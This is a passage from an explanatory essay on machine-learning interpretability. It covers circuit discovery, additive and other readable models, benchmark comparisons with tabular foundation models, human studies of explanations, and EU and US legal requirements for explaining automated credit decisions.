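The contributions of v₂ and v₃ cancel, as do those of v₄ and v₅, so the output always equals x₂. The smallest circuit that gives the correct output is v₁ by itself. The circuit {v₁, v₂, v₃} also gives the correct output. It fails if any one component is removed but still works without both v₂ and v₃, so a search that removes one component at a time could stop there. The circuit {v₂, v₄} is also correct, and neither component works alone, so even a search that tests every subset of a circuit's components could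 stop there.

Finding the smallest circuit is computationally hard in general. Even a search that only guarantees the weaker property of {v₁, v₂, v₃} can require checks whose number grows with the square of the number of components, and each check may need a slow proof. The guarantees apply only to the chosen region of inputs. A proved circuit is much better evidence about a specific behaviour than a sampled one, but people still have to work out what its components mean.

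Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) address this last step in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*. They argue that an explanation of a network should be built by combining explanations of its parts. Building on the work of Tull and colleagues, they require each explanation to be detailed enough to reconstruct what its part computes, within a tolerance ε, and they prefer the shortest explanation that meets this requirement. They also allow researchers to divide the network into parts other than its original layers, as long as its function stays the same, because other parts may be easier to describe.

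This rules out a common weak explanation, in which each part has a plausible label but nobody can use the labels to predict the output. Gauderis and colleagues say that reconstructing each part necessarily recovers the behaviour of the whole. That is true if every reconstruction is exact, but small errors can grow when the parts are combined, as they do in the tent network. ARC met a similar problem in the 432-weight network, where approximations that worked for simple units became less reliable for units that build on them. An explanation therefore needs a limit on the error of the whole as well as a tolerance for each part.

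Proofs can provide such a limit, but ARC doubts that they will work for large networks. A proof has to allow for the worst possible interactions between all the parts, even if these hardly ever matter, so the accuracy it guarantees can be far below the true accuracy. ARC instead assumes that parts do not interact in any special way until someone finds evidence that they do. On a small transformer that finds the largest number in a list, this gave estimates much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did. However, the estimate could be wrong if someone has missed an important interaction.

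### Full or partial understanding

ARC wants a full explanation mainly because partial ones can miss rare failures. Its *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives the example of a system that causes a catastrophe only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is then 10⁻¹⁸, so finding one by random testing would take around 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who knew that the conditions were independent could estimate each one's probability separately, with about three million runs in total. A researcher who understood only the system's usual behaviour might have no reason to look for the danger.

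ARC also argues that people who hope to fully understand large language models should first be able to understand networks with a few hundred weights. Language models can easily do the AlgZoo tasks, so a complete account of one would have to explain how it does them. This is a good argument against claims that a complete account is near, but a weaker guide to how hard any particular behaviour in a large model will be to explain, since the modular addition network was easier to read than a much smaller one.

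Even success by ARC's standard might not make networks less opaque. ARC expects that a full explanation of a large network could be as big as the network and just as incomprehensible to people. An algorithm would use the explanation to calculate how often the network fails. This could make a system much safer, but a rejected loan applicant would still have no explanation of the decision that they could understand. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), ARC's executive director calls the research programme "an ambitious bet".

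Supporters of partial understanding want useful results sooner. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey wrote that the interpretability team at the AI company Anthropic would focus less on complete explanations and more on safety work that could produce results within 18 months. The team had struggled to explain mechanisms completely but was making progress with tools that describe a model's internal activity in words. Anthropic already uses such tools in monitoring systems, although the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

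The small networks partly support both positions. ARC used partial knowledge of the 432-weight network to design a more accurate one, and Zhong and colleagues could tell two algorithms apart without accounting for every weight. This level of detail may be enough to explain why a network gave a particular answer, but it is not enough to know how often the network will fail, because the mistakes can come from the parts the explanation leaves out.

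## Deep networks compared with models built to be readable

Understanding a trained network from its weights is hard, even when the network is tiny. The alternative is to restrict the model before training so that people can read whatever it learns. Researchers call this a *glass-box* model. *DNAMite* (2024) uses the term for any model that a set of simple plots describes completely, including the additive models from the first section.

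### Fitting and reading additive models

The best-known additive method today is the *explainable boosting machine* (EBM), which Rich Caruana, one of the pneumonia researchers, helped to develop. Training starts with a flat curve for every input. The program fits a very small decision tree that uses only one input, say income, to predict the model's current errors, and adds a small fraction of the tree's output to the income curve. It then does the same for debt, using the remaining errors, and so on through all the inputs, repeating the cycle thousands of times. Because each step is small and the program keeps cycling through the inputs, the input fitted first doesn't get all the credit for reducing the errors.

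Each tree uses a single input, so the program can add all the income trees into one table showing the contribution of each income range. For a yes-or-no outcome, the base value and the contributions add up to the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the predicted probability. Suppose a model of loan default has a base of −2.2, equivalent to a probability of 10%. An applicant's income contributes −0.4, their debt +1.1 and their missed payments +0.9. The prediction depends only on these four numbers, which total −0.6, so the predicted probability of default is 1/(1 + e^0.6), or about 35%.

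A neural additive model uses a small network for each curve, and gradient descent trains these networks together. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues found that a plot made from sample points can miss a narrow dip in such a curve. An explainable boosting machine avoids this problem because it stores each curve as a finite table, and a plot can show every entry.

### Pairwise terms

Additive models cannot represent interactions. Take the network that computes the gap between a stated and a recorded income, and suppose the two incomes are independent and spread evenly from 0 to 1. The best additive approximation is

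(x₁² − x₁ + 1/2) + (x₂² − x₂ + 1/2) − 1/3,

which accounts for only a fifth of the variation in the gap. For the applicant with incomes of 0.8 and 0.3, it gives about 0.30 instead of 0.5. Both curves are lowest in the middle, so a reader would conclude that very high and very low incomes are suspicious in themselves.

The usual remedy is to add terms that each depend on two inputs, which a reader can view as heat maps. One such term represents the gap exactly. EBMs select pairs of inputs with a method called FAST. For each pair, FAST divides the plane into four rectangles by making one cut along each input, then estimates how much a separate constant in each rectangle would reduce the remaining errors. The program then fits full terms only for the most promising pairs.

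In *Rethinking GA2Ms*, Dimitriadis, Machlanski and colleagues (2026) instead include every pair of inputs, using smooth curves called splines. In their experiments, models without pairs did worse on every data set, while terms with three inputs took a lot of computation and did not seem to help much.

### Rule lists, formulas and networks with readable parts

A *rule list* is a series of if-then rules in which the first rule that applies determines the prediction. Cynthia Rudin gives an example in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019). It predicts that a defendant will be rearrested within two years if the defendant is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. Otherwise it predicts no rearrest. It was about as accurate as COMPAS, a proprietary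 system that some US courts use.

Symbolic regression works best when a short formula exists and the researcher has some idea of its form. Li (2026), in *Compositional Function Networks*, fitted noisy data from the equation 2 sin(1.5t + π/4) and recovered the amplitude as 1.9988 and the frequency as 1.4999. But the model was a single sine function, so the form of the law was given and training only had to find three numbers.

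Li's networks are more general than this example. They combine named functions, such as sines, polynomials and bell curves, by applying them one after another, side by side, or with weights that depend on the input. On a breast cancer data set, they were 98.7% accurate, compared with 97.4% for an EBM. The data set has only 569 rows, and Li held out a fifth of them, so the difference is one or two patients.

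These networks may also be hard to read. In a case study on the same data, the network has one polynomial, three bell curves and two S-shaped curves, each taking all 30 inputs. A reader would have to make sense of 180 coordinates to know where the six functions are centred or which way they point.

χ-nets, which Thomas Dooms, Ward Gauderis and colleagues proposed in 2025, restrict the composition in a different way. Their layers multiply weighted sums together instead of using units that switch on and off. The whole network is then a polynomial, which researchers can analyse with the tools of linear algebra. This helps a specialist to study the weights, but a loan officer could not read the polynomial.

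### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin argues that people should not use black boxes for high-stakes decisions when a readable model would do. A post-hoc explanation that always agreed with the black box could replace it, and one that sometimes disagrees is wrong in those cases. For example, the shortcut that begins by multiplying the input by 512 explains the tent network perfectly, so anyone who has the shortcut no longer needs the network.

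The argument depends on readable models being accurate enough. Rudin limits her claim to data with meaningful inputs, such as most tables. She finds that when such data are carefully prepared, complicated models often have little or no advantage. She also thinks readable models can eventually lead to better accuracy, because analysts can see what has gone wrong and fix it.

Her theoretical reason is the Rashomon effect, in which many different models have almost the same error. Suppose the best model is wrong on 10% of cases and a lender would accept 11%. Any model that disagrees with the best one on at most 1% of cases is accurate enough. If there are many different models with errors close to 10%, a simple model has to closely match only one of them, so some simple model is more likely to be accurate enough.

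This is a reason to look for a simple model, but it does not guarantee that one exists. If fraud depended only on the gap between two incomes, every accurate model would have to represent that gap. There could be millions of such models, none of them additive. The lender can find out whether an accurate readable model exists only by fitting some and comparing their errors with those of the best alternatives.

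### Accuracy on recent benchmarks

Older comparisons mostly supported Rudin. Dimitriadis and colleagues describe one by Kruschel and colleagues, in which seven kinds of additive model were competitive with five black-box models on 20 data sets. A systematic review, *Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* (2025), also found additive models competitive on tabular data, although results varied greatly between papers.

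Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) made a more careful comparison in *TabArena*. They reviewed 1,053 data sets from earlier studies and kept 51 that represent real prediction tasks, with between 500 and 250,000 training rows. For most models, they tried up to 201 settings and combined the best ones. They report the results as Elo ratings, which are also used in chess. A model rated 400 points above another should beat it on about 91% of data sets. The rating of a random forest (a collection of decision trees) with default settings is fixed at 1,000.

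In 2025, the EBM had an Elo rating of 1,292, and the best model, a neural network called RealMLP, had 1,569. With that gap, RealMLP should beat the EBM on about 83% of data sets. LightGBM, which adds up many decision trees that can each use several inputs, was close behind at 1,532.

The top of the leaderboard has since changed completely, and the leaders are now *tabular foundation models*. These are large networks that developers usually train in advance on huge numbers of artificial tables. A user supplies a new table with known outcomes, and the network predicts the missing outcomes without further training. *TabAbax* (Cheng, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the leaderboard from autumn 2026, with 99 entries. The last two columns below show how much lower the best model's error on each data set was, on average, than the error of the model in that row.

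| Model | Elo, 38 classification data sets | Elo, 13 regression data sets | Room for improvement, classification | Room for improvement, regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular (foundation model) | 1,920 | 2,395 | 5.7% | 0.7% |
| LightGBM | 1,416 | 1,515 | 19.3% | 10.6% |
| EBM | 1,302 | 1,150 | 22.1% | 16.4% |
| Linear model | 1,070 | 435 | 32.1% | 38.7% |

Over all 51 data sets, Kumo-Tabular leads the EBM by 703 points, so it should win about 98% of the time. This is the strongest evidence against the claim that readable models are usually as accurate as black boxes. In classification, though, the EBM is much closer to LightGBM than LightGBM is to Kumo-Tabular. The claim was roughly right about the black boxes of its time, but the newest ones outperform both those older black boxes and the readable models.

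Elo ratings reflect how often a model wins but not by how much, which makes the EBM's gap in regression look worse than it is. The EBM's rating is lower for regression than for classification, but it also has less room for improvement there. The EBM entries in the table combine several EBMs, which are harder to read than one, and averaging their predicted probabilities does not give an exactly additive model. With a single tuned setting, the EBM's overall rating falls from 1,254 to 1,220.

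The benchmark also leaves open whether an equally accurate readable model exists, since it shows only that current training programs do not find one. Foundation models may win partly because they use limited data better, not only because they represent more complicated functions. Erickson and colleagues also did not let anyone improve the inputs by hand, which is where Rudin expects readable models to gain. In the example with two incomes, adding their difference as an input would let an additive model represent the gap exactly. Better inputs could help black boxes too, so it is unclear how much this would change the rankings.

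### Where the gap is small and where it is large

Results on individual data sets are more useful to a lender or a hospital than an average. The table below covers five data sets from the 2025 version of TabArena. The last column shows how much of the best model's improvement over a linear model the EBM also achieved.

| Task | Measure | Linear model | EBM | Best model type | EBM's share of the gain |
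|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food delivery times | Error | 8.27 | 7.41 | 7.37 | 95% |
| Serious credit problems | AUC | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 | 92% |
| Customers leaving a bank | AUC | 0.773 | 0.864 | 0.874 | 90% |
| Types of object in the sky | Log loss | 0.139 | 0.081 | 0.072 | 87% |
| Biological activity of molecules | Error | 0.937 | 0.853 | 0.734 | 41% |

The first three tasks have inputs with everyday meanings, and most of the benefit of a complicated model comes from replacing straight lines with curves and adding a few pairwise terms. On the molecule data, even a method that copies the outcomes of the most similar molecules had a lower error than the EBM (0.806). The columns in that data encode pieces of chemical structure. Their effects depend heavily on one another, and most people could not interpret them. These figures predate the newest foundation models, so the gaps may be larger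 now.

*Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026), a newer medical comparison, still found almost no gap. On the study's main set of inputs, an EBM scored 0.8430, the tree method CatBoost 0.8439, and the foundation model TabICL 0.8440. The researchers had decided in advance that differences below 0.005 would not matter. The EBM took 0.1 seconds to score 88,413 people, while TabICL took about 19 minutes on a graphics processor.

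*FlagGAM* (2026) converts each input into yes-or-no flags and adds up their effects. This additive model was competitive on classification tasks but fell behind EBMs and tree ensembles on California house prices and wine quality. Giving the same flags to a random forest improved the classification results. This suggests that the flags contained information the additive model could not use, probably because it could not combine flags from different inputs.

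Black-box models also lose some of their advantage when future cases differ from past ones. Dimitriadis and colleagues removed whole regions of the input space from the training data of 40 regression tasks, then tested models on those regions. Their pairwise model lost significantly less accuracy than LightGBM. On 300 ordinary data sets, the pairwise model ranked in the top third of about 30 models.

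Foundation models have also struggled with some difficult data. *Beyond IID* (2026) found that tuned conventional models beat open-source foundation models on very large tables and on groups absent from the training data, such as patients from a new hospital. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that its new model narrowed these gaps but tuned neural networks still led. The *Beyond IID* leaderboard reproduced in Cheng and colleagues' report does not include an EBM, so it does not show whether additive models do better on such data.

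A lender could also try to make a foundation model partly readable. Miftachov, Charron and Valentin (2026), in *Interpretable Tabular Foundation Models via In-Context Kernel Regression*, replace the last layer of such a model so that every prediction is a weighted average of known outcomes. The lender can then see that a prediction of 35% comes mainly from, say, 20 past applicants. On 55 data sets, the modified model was about as accurate as existing foundation models. But the earlier layers, which nobody can read, still determine which applicants count as similar.

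### Ambiguous curves and crowded plots

An additive model can be exact and still mislead its readers when inputs are correlated. Suppose the stated and recorded incomes are the same for nearly every past applicant, and a model adds a curve g₁(x₁) for one to a curve g₂(x₂) for the other. Adding any function h to the first curve and subtracting it from the second gives

[g₁(x₁) + h(x₁)] + [g₂(x₂) − h(x₂)],

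which makes the same predictions whenever x₁ = x₂. The data therefore cannot determine either curve by itself. One model might use x₁ alone and another 2x₁ − x₂, where a higher recorded income appears to lower the score. Each set of curves correctly describes its own model, but a reader should not treat either as a fact about applicants. This also limits the benefit of editing a curve by hand, as the pneumonia researchers planned to do with asthma, because a correlated input may carry part of the same effect.

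Pairwise terms create an ambiguity even within a single model. For two inputs that are each 0 or 1,

x₁x₂ = x₁/2 + x₂/2 − |x₁ − x₂|/2.

The left side has only an interaction, with no separate effects. On the right side, each input adds a half by itself, and a penalty applies if the inputs differ. The two sides give identical outputs but different plots. Software can pick one form by convention, such as requiring each pairwise term to average zero along every row and column of its heat map, and the reader has to know which convention it uses.

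The number of pairwise terms grows quickly with the number of inputs. A model with 20 inputs and every possible pair has 20 curves and 190 heat maps, so a person checking one prediction would have to add 210 contributions to the base. In *BAM*, Koike (2026) argues that the heat maps of EBMs and similar models are often too irregular to interpret or compare with expert knowledge, even one at a time. Koike instead limits each pairwise term to a single smooth bump, which can have a different width on each side. On six data sets, this model's accuracy was comparable to that of standard additive models and approached that of models with unrestricted pairs. Koike also shows that users have to trade accuracy against the number of terms they inspect.

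### Criteria for inherent explainability

Researchers have tried to test whether a model is readable instead of relying on intuition. The test in *Explanation Beyond Intuition* (Merry, Riddle and Warren, 2025) requires an explanation of every part of a model and of how the parts combine. Each explanation needs a claim that the intended audience can understand and evidence that the claim is true of the model.

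Their criterion explains the difference between small and large linear models. Each coefficient has a clear meaning whether a regression has five inputs or 10,000, but "these effects add up" is a useful summary of five effects and hardly helps anyone understand predictions based on 10,000. A large regression can still meet the criterion if its inputs form meaningful groups, such as laboratory results and medications, that a person can understand one at a time.

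Merry and colleagues apply the test to PREDICT, a model of heart disease risk that about a third of primary care practices in New Zealand use. It has 12 inputs and three interactions, which they sort into four groups. They claim, for example, that each extra year of age raises the risk by about 7–8%, so ten years roughly double it. They checked their claims against the published model but did not test whether doctors or patients understand them.

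Merry and colleagues are less convincing about why ordinary networks fail. Their example network has four inputs, two hidden layers of 16 units, and 336 connections. Those connections have 2³³⁶ possible subsets, too many to search for meaningful parts. But a linear model with 336 coefficients has just as many subsets, and its parts are obvious. Researchers also found the clock method in a much larger network without searching every subset. Merry and colleagues present their criterion as sufficient but not necessary, so a network that has not met it may still have an explanation that nobody has found.

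*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes testing whether a user can predict the model's output. The user translates the inputs into their own terms, predicts the output by their own reasoning, and compares that prediction with the model's. The model is interpretable to that user if the two predictions always agree, and partly interpretable if they agree on some inputs. Interpretability therefore depends on the user and is a matter of degree.

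Checking every combination of inputs is usually impractical. Additive models make the test much easier to pass, because a person who knows the base and the effect of each input can work out every prediction. For other models, Barbiero and colleagues suggest finding a few concepts that contain everything relevant to the output and checking only the step from concepts to output. The step from inputs to concepts could remain opaque.

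The two tests can give different results for the same model. Someone who knows the shortcut for the tent network can predict its output for every input, which is enough to meet Barbiero and colleagues' test. Merry and colleagues would also require an account of what the ten layers do and how they combine.

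## How people and institutions fare with explanations

Barbiero and colleagues consider a model interpretable to people who can predict its output. Experiments show that people can get better at predicting a model's output without making better decisions. In lending, explanations also have a legal purpose, because many rejected applicants have a right to reasons for the decision.

### Estimating apartment prices with a readable model

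In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated apartment prices, most with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its floor area and distance from the subway.

The researchers varied only how they presented the model. It used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or all eight, and participants either saw its coefficients or did not. Both versions were linear, accounted for 82% of the variation in prices, and gave almost identical predictions. A linear model consists entirely of its coefficients, so participants who saw them had a completely faithful explanation.

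In the first experiment, 998 people used one of the four versions and 252 had no model. For each apartment, those with a model guessed what it would predict, saw the prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. People who saw the coefficients of the two-input model were best at guessing its predictions. But they followed the model no more closely than people who used the eight-input version without seeing its coefficients. Following it more closely would have helped, because on average the model was more accurate than the people using it.

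The last two apartments had unusual layouts. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so its prediction for a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms was far too high. People who saw the coefficients had the information to notice this mistake, but they stayed closer to the bad prediction than people who didn't see them. The same thing happened in a second experiment with 750 people, in which prices were a tenth as high.

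Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the coefficients distracted people from the apartment. In the third experiment, 1,000 people estimated every price before they knew there would be a model. Those who then saw the coefficients were better at correcting the model's mistakes than people who saw them in the first two experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual, and this almost eliminated the disadvantage of seeing the coefficients. In the first two experiments, people's estimates were also least accurate when they saw the eight-input model with its coefficients, so additive models with dozens of plots may have the same problem.

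The participants were members of the public recruited online, with only a few minutes of practice. A loan officer who used the same model every day might learn to spot its mistakes. Still, the results show that a faithful explanation of a simple model can fail to help users and even make them worse at noticing errors.

### What an explanation adds to a prediction

In the first experiment, people with any version of the model estimated the prices of ordinary apartments more accurately than people without one. The four versions helped about equally, so almost all of the benefit came from the prediction. A study that only compared people given an explained prediction with people given no help would have wrongly attributed the benefit to the explanation.

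Newer studies often include a group that sees only the prediction. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) also separates how often people accept the AI's answer when it is right from how often they reject it and find the correct answer when it is wrong. Average accuracy combines these two rates, but an explanation that makes people trust all of the AI's answers more would raise the first and lower the second.

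*Beyond AI advice* (2026), the largest recent comparison, covers 50,390 decisions by 1,423 people across 16 experimental conditions with explanations. Among expert dermatologists, advice with an explanation was no better than advice alone. The paper proposes instead that people and the AI judge each case independently, with a tie-breaker when they disagree. This raised the dermatologists' accuracy by 3 percentage points. It was more accurate than explained advice in 11 of the 16 conditions, about equal in two and worse in three. Withholding the AI's answer until people had formed their own judgement also seemed to help in the third apartment experiment.

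*Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested explanations written by large language models. Of the 80 people who saw only the prediction, 24 were more accurate than the AI. The proportion was similar for people who also saw a neutral explanation and lower for those who saw a persuasive one. With groups of this size, each proportion has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points, so the study could easily have missed a small benefit from neutral explanations.

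Explanations help in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two trials in which people had an AI's prediction and some also had an explanation. All three types of explanation it examined made people better at detecting fake hotel reviews, but explanations made little difference when people judged whether a text was positive or negative. Making full use of the text could have raised accuracy over the prediction alone by roughly 10% in the first task and 15% in the second, but the explanations in the second trial gave people little new information about the right answer.

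This is a good account of when explanations improve decisions, but it does not require them to be faithful. Highlighting suspicious phrases could help someone spot a fake review even if the model relied on something else, such as the review's length. Even a perfectly faithful explanation does not improve the decision if it only repeats what the person can already see.

Developers can also train explanations to be useful. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026), people judged whether a person or an AI had written a text. They were right 63.8% of the time with explanations trained using data on human decisions. With each of five other kinds of explanation, they correctly identified no more than 50% of the AI-written texts.

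The researchers also ran the test with a language model in place of the human participants. The model was right 76.4% of the time with the untrained explanations, while people did little better than chance. Simulated users can therefore make an explanation look much more helpful than it is.

### What EU law requires

A person who receives a decision has different needs from someone who uses a model to make one. In February 2025, the EU's highest court ruled on what companies must tell such people. The case began when an Austrian mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025), the customer in fact had a good credit score.

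The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to provide it. The EU court had to decide what the company had to do in practice.

According to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on the ruling, the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. Handing over an algorithm alone is not enough. The law firm Bristows and the Swiss banking law centre CDBF both report that a detailed description of every step is not enough either, because the information has to be concise and easy to understand. CDBF adds that the Court based this on the purpose of the information,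 which is to let people express their view of the decision and challenge it.

A company can always provide two exact descriptions of a deep network, its formula and the list of its steps, but neither meets the Court's standard. The ruling requires a short, accurate account of the procedure, which people usually lack when a model is opaque.

The Court also suggested an easier option, which is to tell the person to what extent a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce just by running the model on altered inputs. Such an explanation can be correct about the model's outputs without describing the procedure that produced them. The Court said only that this option could be appropriate, so it is unclear whether a counterfactual would be enough by itself.

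Companies cannot avoid the duty to explain simply by calling their model a trade secret. They must give the disputed information to a court or supervisory authority, which decides how much the person may see.

The GDPR's right to contest a decision covers only decisions based solely on automated processing, although the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a 2023 credit-scoring case that "decision" has a broad meaning. The EU's newer Consumer Credit Directive applies from 20 November 2026. It lets consumers ask for a clear explanation of any credit assessment that involves automated processing of personal data, including the assessment's logic and its effect on the decision.

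Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this right applies from 2 August 2026, but only where other EU law does not already provide it. Górski (2026) therefore concludes in *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* that Article 86 does not cover credit scoring, where the Consumer Credit Directive applies. The article is likely to matter more for other high-risk uses.

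### How US lenders choose their reasons

Under 1976 amendments to the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a US lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an *adverse action notice* that states either the principal reasons or how to obtain them. Lenders usually pick the reasons from a standard list of *reason codes*, such as one for too many recent credit applications.

Under *Comment for 1002.9*, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official interpretation of this rule, the reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender scored, and the lender may not leave out a principal one. A lender must disclose "age of automobile" if that was a principal reason, even if the applicant cannot see what it has to do with credit. But the lender need not explain how a factor counted against the applicant. It can list "length of residence" without stating that the residence was too short.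 The CFPB also considers more than four reasons unlikely to help the applicant.

An applicant may therefore learn very little about the model from a notice that meets these requirements. The lender also has some freedom in choosing the reasons. Two accepted methods are to find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average of people who only just passed, or furthest below the average of all applicants.

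Suppose an applicant gets 20 points for payment history and 10 for debt. If people who barely passed average 35 and 20, payment history has the larger shortfall, by 15 points to 10. If all applicants average 38 and 32, debt has the larger shortfall, by 22 points to 18. The lender could correctly give either as the main reason, depending on which comparison it chose.

Complex models add further choices. Shanklin and colleagues examine a procedure that Nair and colleagues, researchers at the bank Wells Fargo, proposed for such models. It has three steps:

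1. Group related inputs into factors that match a reason the lender can state, such as several measures of credit history.
2. Compare the applicant with an approved reference profile, and use Shapley values to divide the difference in the log odds of default among the factors.
3. Put the factors with the largest scores in the notice.

Shanklin and colleagues show that choosing the reasons in a notice by Shapley value can leave out the problems an applicant would gain most from fixing. In their example, a short credit history and high use of available credit raise the log odds by 4, but only when they occur together. Late payments add 3 and recent credit applications add 2.5, each independently. Shapley values split the joint effect equally, giving 2 to each problem, so a notice with two reasons lists late payments and recent applications. Yet correcting either of the other two problems would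 lower the log odds by 4.

If the penalty of 4 instead applied whenever *either* problem was present, correcting only one would achieve nothing, but the Shapley values would be the same.

| Factor | Shapley value in both cases | Gain from fixing it alone, if the penalty needs both problems | Gain from fixing it alone, if either problem is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Recent credit applications | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
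| Short credit history | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| High use of available credit | 2 | 4 | 0 |

The two applicants would get identical notices, even though their best next steps differ. A notice with four reasons would list every factor, but it still would not show which ones interact. Leaving out a factor matters most if a record is wrong, because an applicant whose credit use was misreported would have no reason to check it if the notice listed only late payments and recent applications.

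The explanation also depends on the reference profile. In their illustration, Nair and colleagues use a profile with a favourable value for every input. Shanklin and colleagues argue for a profile close to the cut-off, because applicants need to know why they fell short of approval, not how they differ from an ideal borrower. Nair and colleagues' procedure also allows a profile close to the cut-off.

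Explanations can differ even when the reference group is close to the cut-off. Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, simulated an applicant who had recently been seriously late with payments and was using 53% of their available revolving credit, such as credit cards. Compared with a broad group who had only just passed, late payment was the main reason for the applicant's worse score. When the same model was used to compare the applicant with passing applicants who had more similar payment problems and used 27% of their credit on average, the main reason became revolving credit use.

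Sudjianto and Burakov also warn against treating a factor's contribution to the score as a measure of what it tells us about the applicant. Suppose people with a certain credit record default 10% of the time, and learning how they use revolving credit raises the estimate to 20%. The odds rise from 1/9 to 1/4, so this information adds ln 2.25, or about 0.81, to the log odds. If the rest of the record already reflected the same financial stress, the information would add almost nothing, even if the model gave it a large weight. Similarly, if the same late payment appears twice in the record, each copy adds nothing once the other is known, although the late payment itself is informative.

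### The present state of the US rules

In a 2022 circular, the CFPB stated that lenders using complex algorithms had the same duty to give accurate reasons as other lenders. A second circular, in 2023, covered the use of the CFPB's sample forms. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* lists both as withdrawn on May 12, 2025, along with dozens of documents on other subjects.

The withdrawal did not remove the duty because, as Shanklin and colleagues point out, the law and the official interpretation are still in place. The withdrawal removed an explicit statement that opacity is no excuse, but the official interpretation still requires lenders to describe the factors they actually scored. A new rule in 2026 removed the "effects test", which concerns practices that are neutral on paper but harm a protected group, but it did not change the notice requirements.

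Congress required the notices partly because it expected lenders to discriminate less if they had to explain their decisions. This works only if the reasons are faithful, since otherwise a lender could blame a short credit history for a decision it based on race.

### Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

European law links explanations to the right to challenge a decision. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, argue that the usual explanation methods give people little to challenge it with. They judge a lender's decisions by the lender's own standard. If the lender wants to approve everyone whose probability of repaying is above some threshold, a refusal is wrong when the applicant's true probability, given their correct data, is above that threshold.

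An applicant might compare an explanation with common sense. Suppose a lender refuses someone with an income of 40,000, and a counterfactual explanation shows that it would have approved them with an income of 40,100. If two such similar people should get the same decision, the model must be wrong about one of them, but the mistake could be approving the person with 40,100 rather than refusing the one with 40,000.

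LIME has the same weakness. It might show that asking for a larger loan would raise an applicant's chance of approval, which seems backwards. If it really is backwards, and LIME's linear formula fits closely enough, some of the model's probabilities near this applicant must be wrong, but the applicant's true probability of repaying could still be far below the threshold. Freiesleben and colleagues prove similar results for all three methods they study, the third being Anchors. Even when the person's common sense is correct, the conflict shows only that the model makes an error somewhere nearby, as most models do.

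Linear models have this limit too. A complete explanation of the linear credit score in the first section shows how an applicant got 50 points, but not whether 50 was the right score. To show that a decision was wrong, a person needs evidence about themselves or about the reliability of the prediction. Freiesleben and colleagues recommend three kinds of such evidence.

The most familiar ground for contesting a loan refusal is evidence that the lender's data are wrong. An applicant needs to see the values the lender used and be able to rerun the model with corrected ones. If the corrected values lead to approval, the lender would have to doubt its own model to defend the refusal.

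A person could also present facts that the model never considered. If a program accuses a student of cheating, for example, the student could show earlier drafts of the essay. Freiesleben and colleagues argue that more evidence cannot increase the expected number of wrong decisions. This is true of an ideal model that treats both kinds of mistake as equally bad, but real models can get worse with more inputs. In practice, a human would usually have to judge the new evidence.

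Their most original proposal is to report how many equally good models disagree about the person. Suppose a lender trains 100 models that differ only in choices such as the random seed, and 70 refuse the applicant while 30 approve. At least 30 of the models are wrong whichever decision is correct, so a model chosen at random has at least a 30% chance of being wrong about this applicant.

If 30 of the 100 models approve and the other 70 refuse, the decision depended partly on chance, which is a reasonable ground for reviewing it. The 30% is not the probability that the refusal is wrong, because if refusal is correct, the 30 models that approve are the mistaken ones. Agreement among the models is less informative, since all 100 could share the same mistake. In the pneumonia example, retraining on the same hospital records might well have produced many models that treated asthma as protective.

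Freiesleben and colleagues argue that the GDPR may already give people a right to all this evidence, and that explanations from the usual methods should not count as an adequate effort to comply. They accept that training many models and giving applicants access to them could be expensive and expose business secrets.

Their proofs show only that the usual explanations cannot establish that a decision was wrong. The Court requires an explanation that enables a person to understand and challenge the decision, not one that proves their case in advance. A counterfactual that mentions a recorded income of 30,000 could alert an applicant who earns 60,000 to the mistake. Explanations can therefore help someone find grounds for a challenge, though proving the error requires other evidence.

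### Reasons that justify a decision

Górski objects to the usual explanations for a different reason. Telling an applicant that being 55 contributed 40% to a refusal may describe the model correctly, but does not explain why a lender may refuse someone on that basis. Górski calls this a "regulatory fiction", in which companies formally comply with transparency rules without helping anyone. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) reports a similar point from Edwards and Veale, who argued in 2017 that attribution scores can be accurate and still mean little to someone who cannot use them to challenge or correct the decision.

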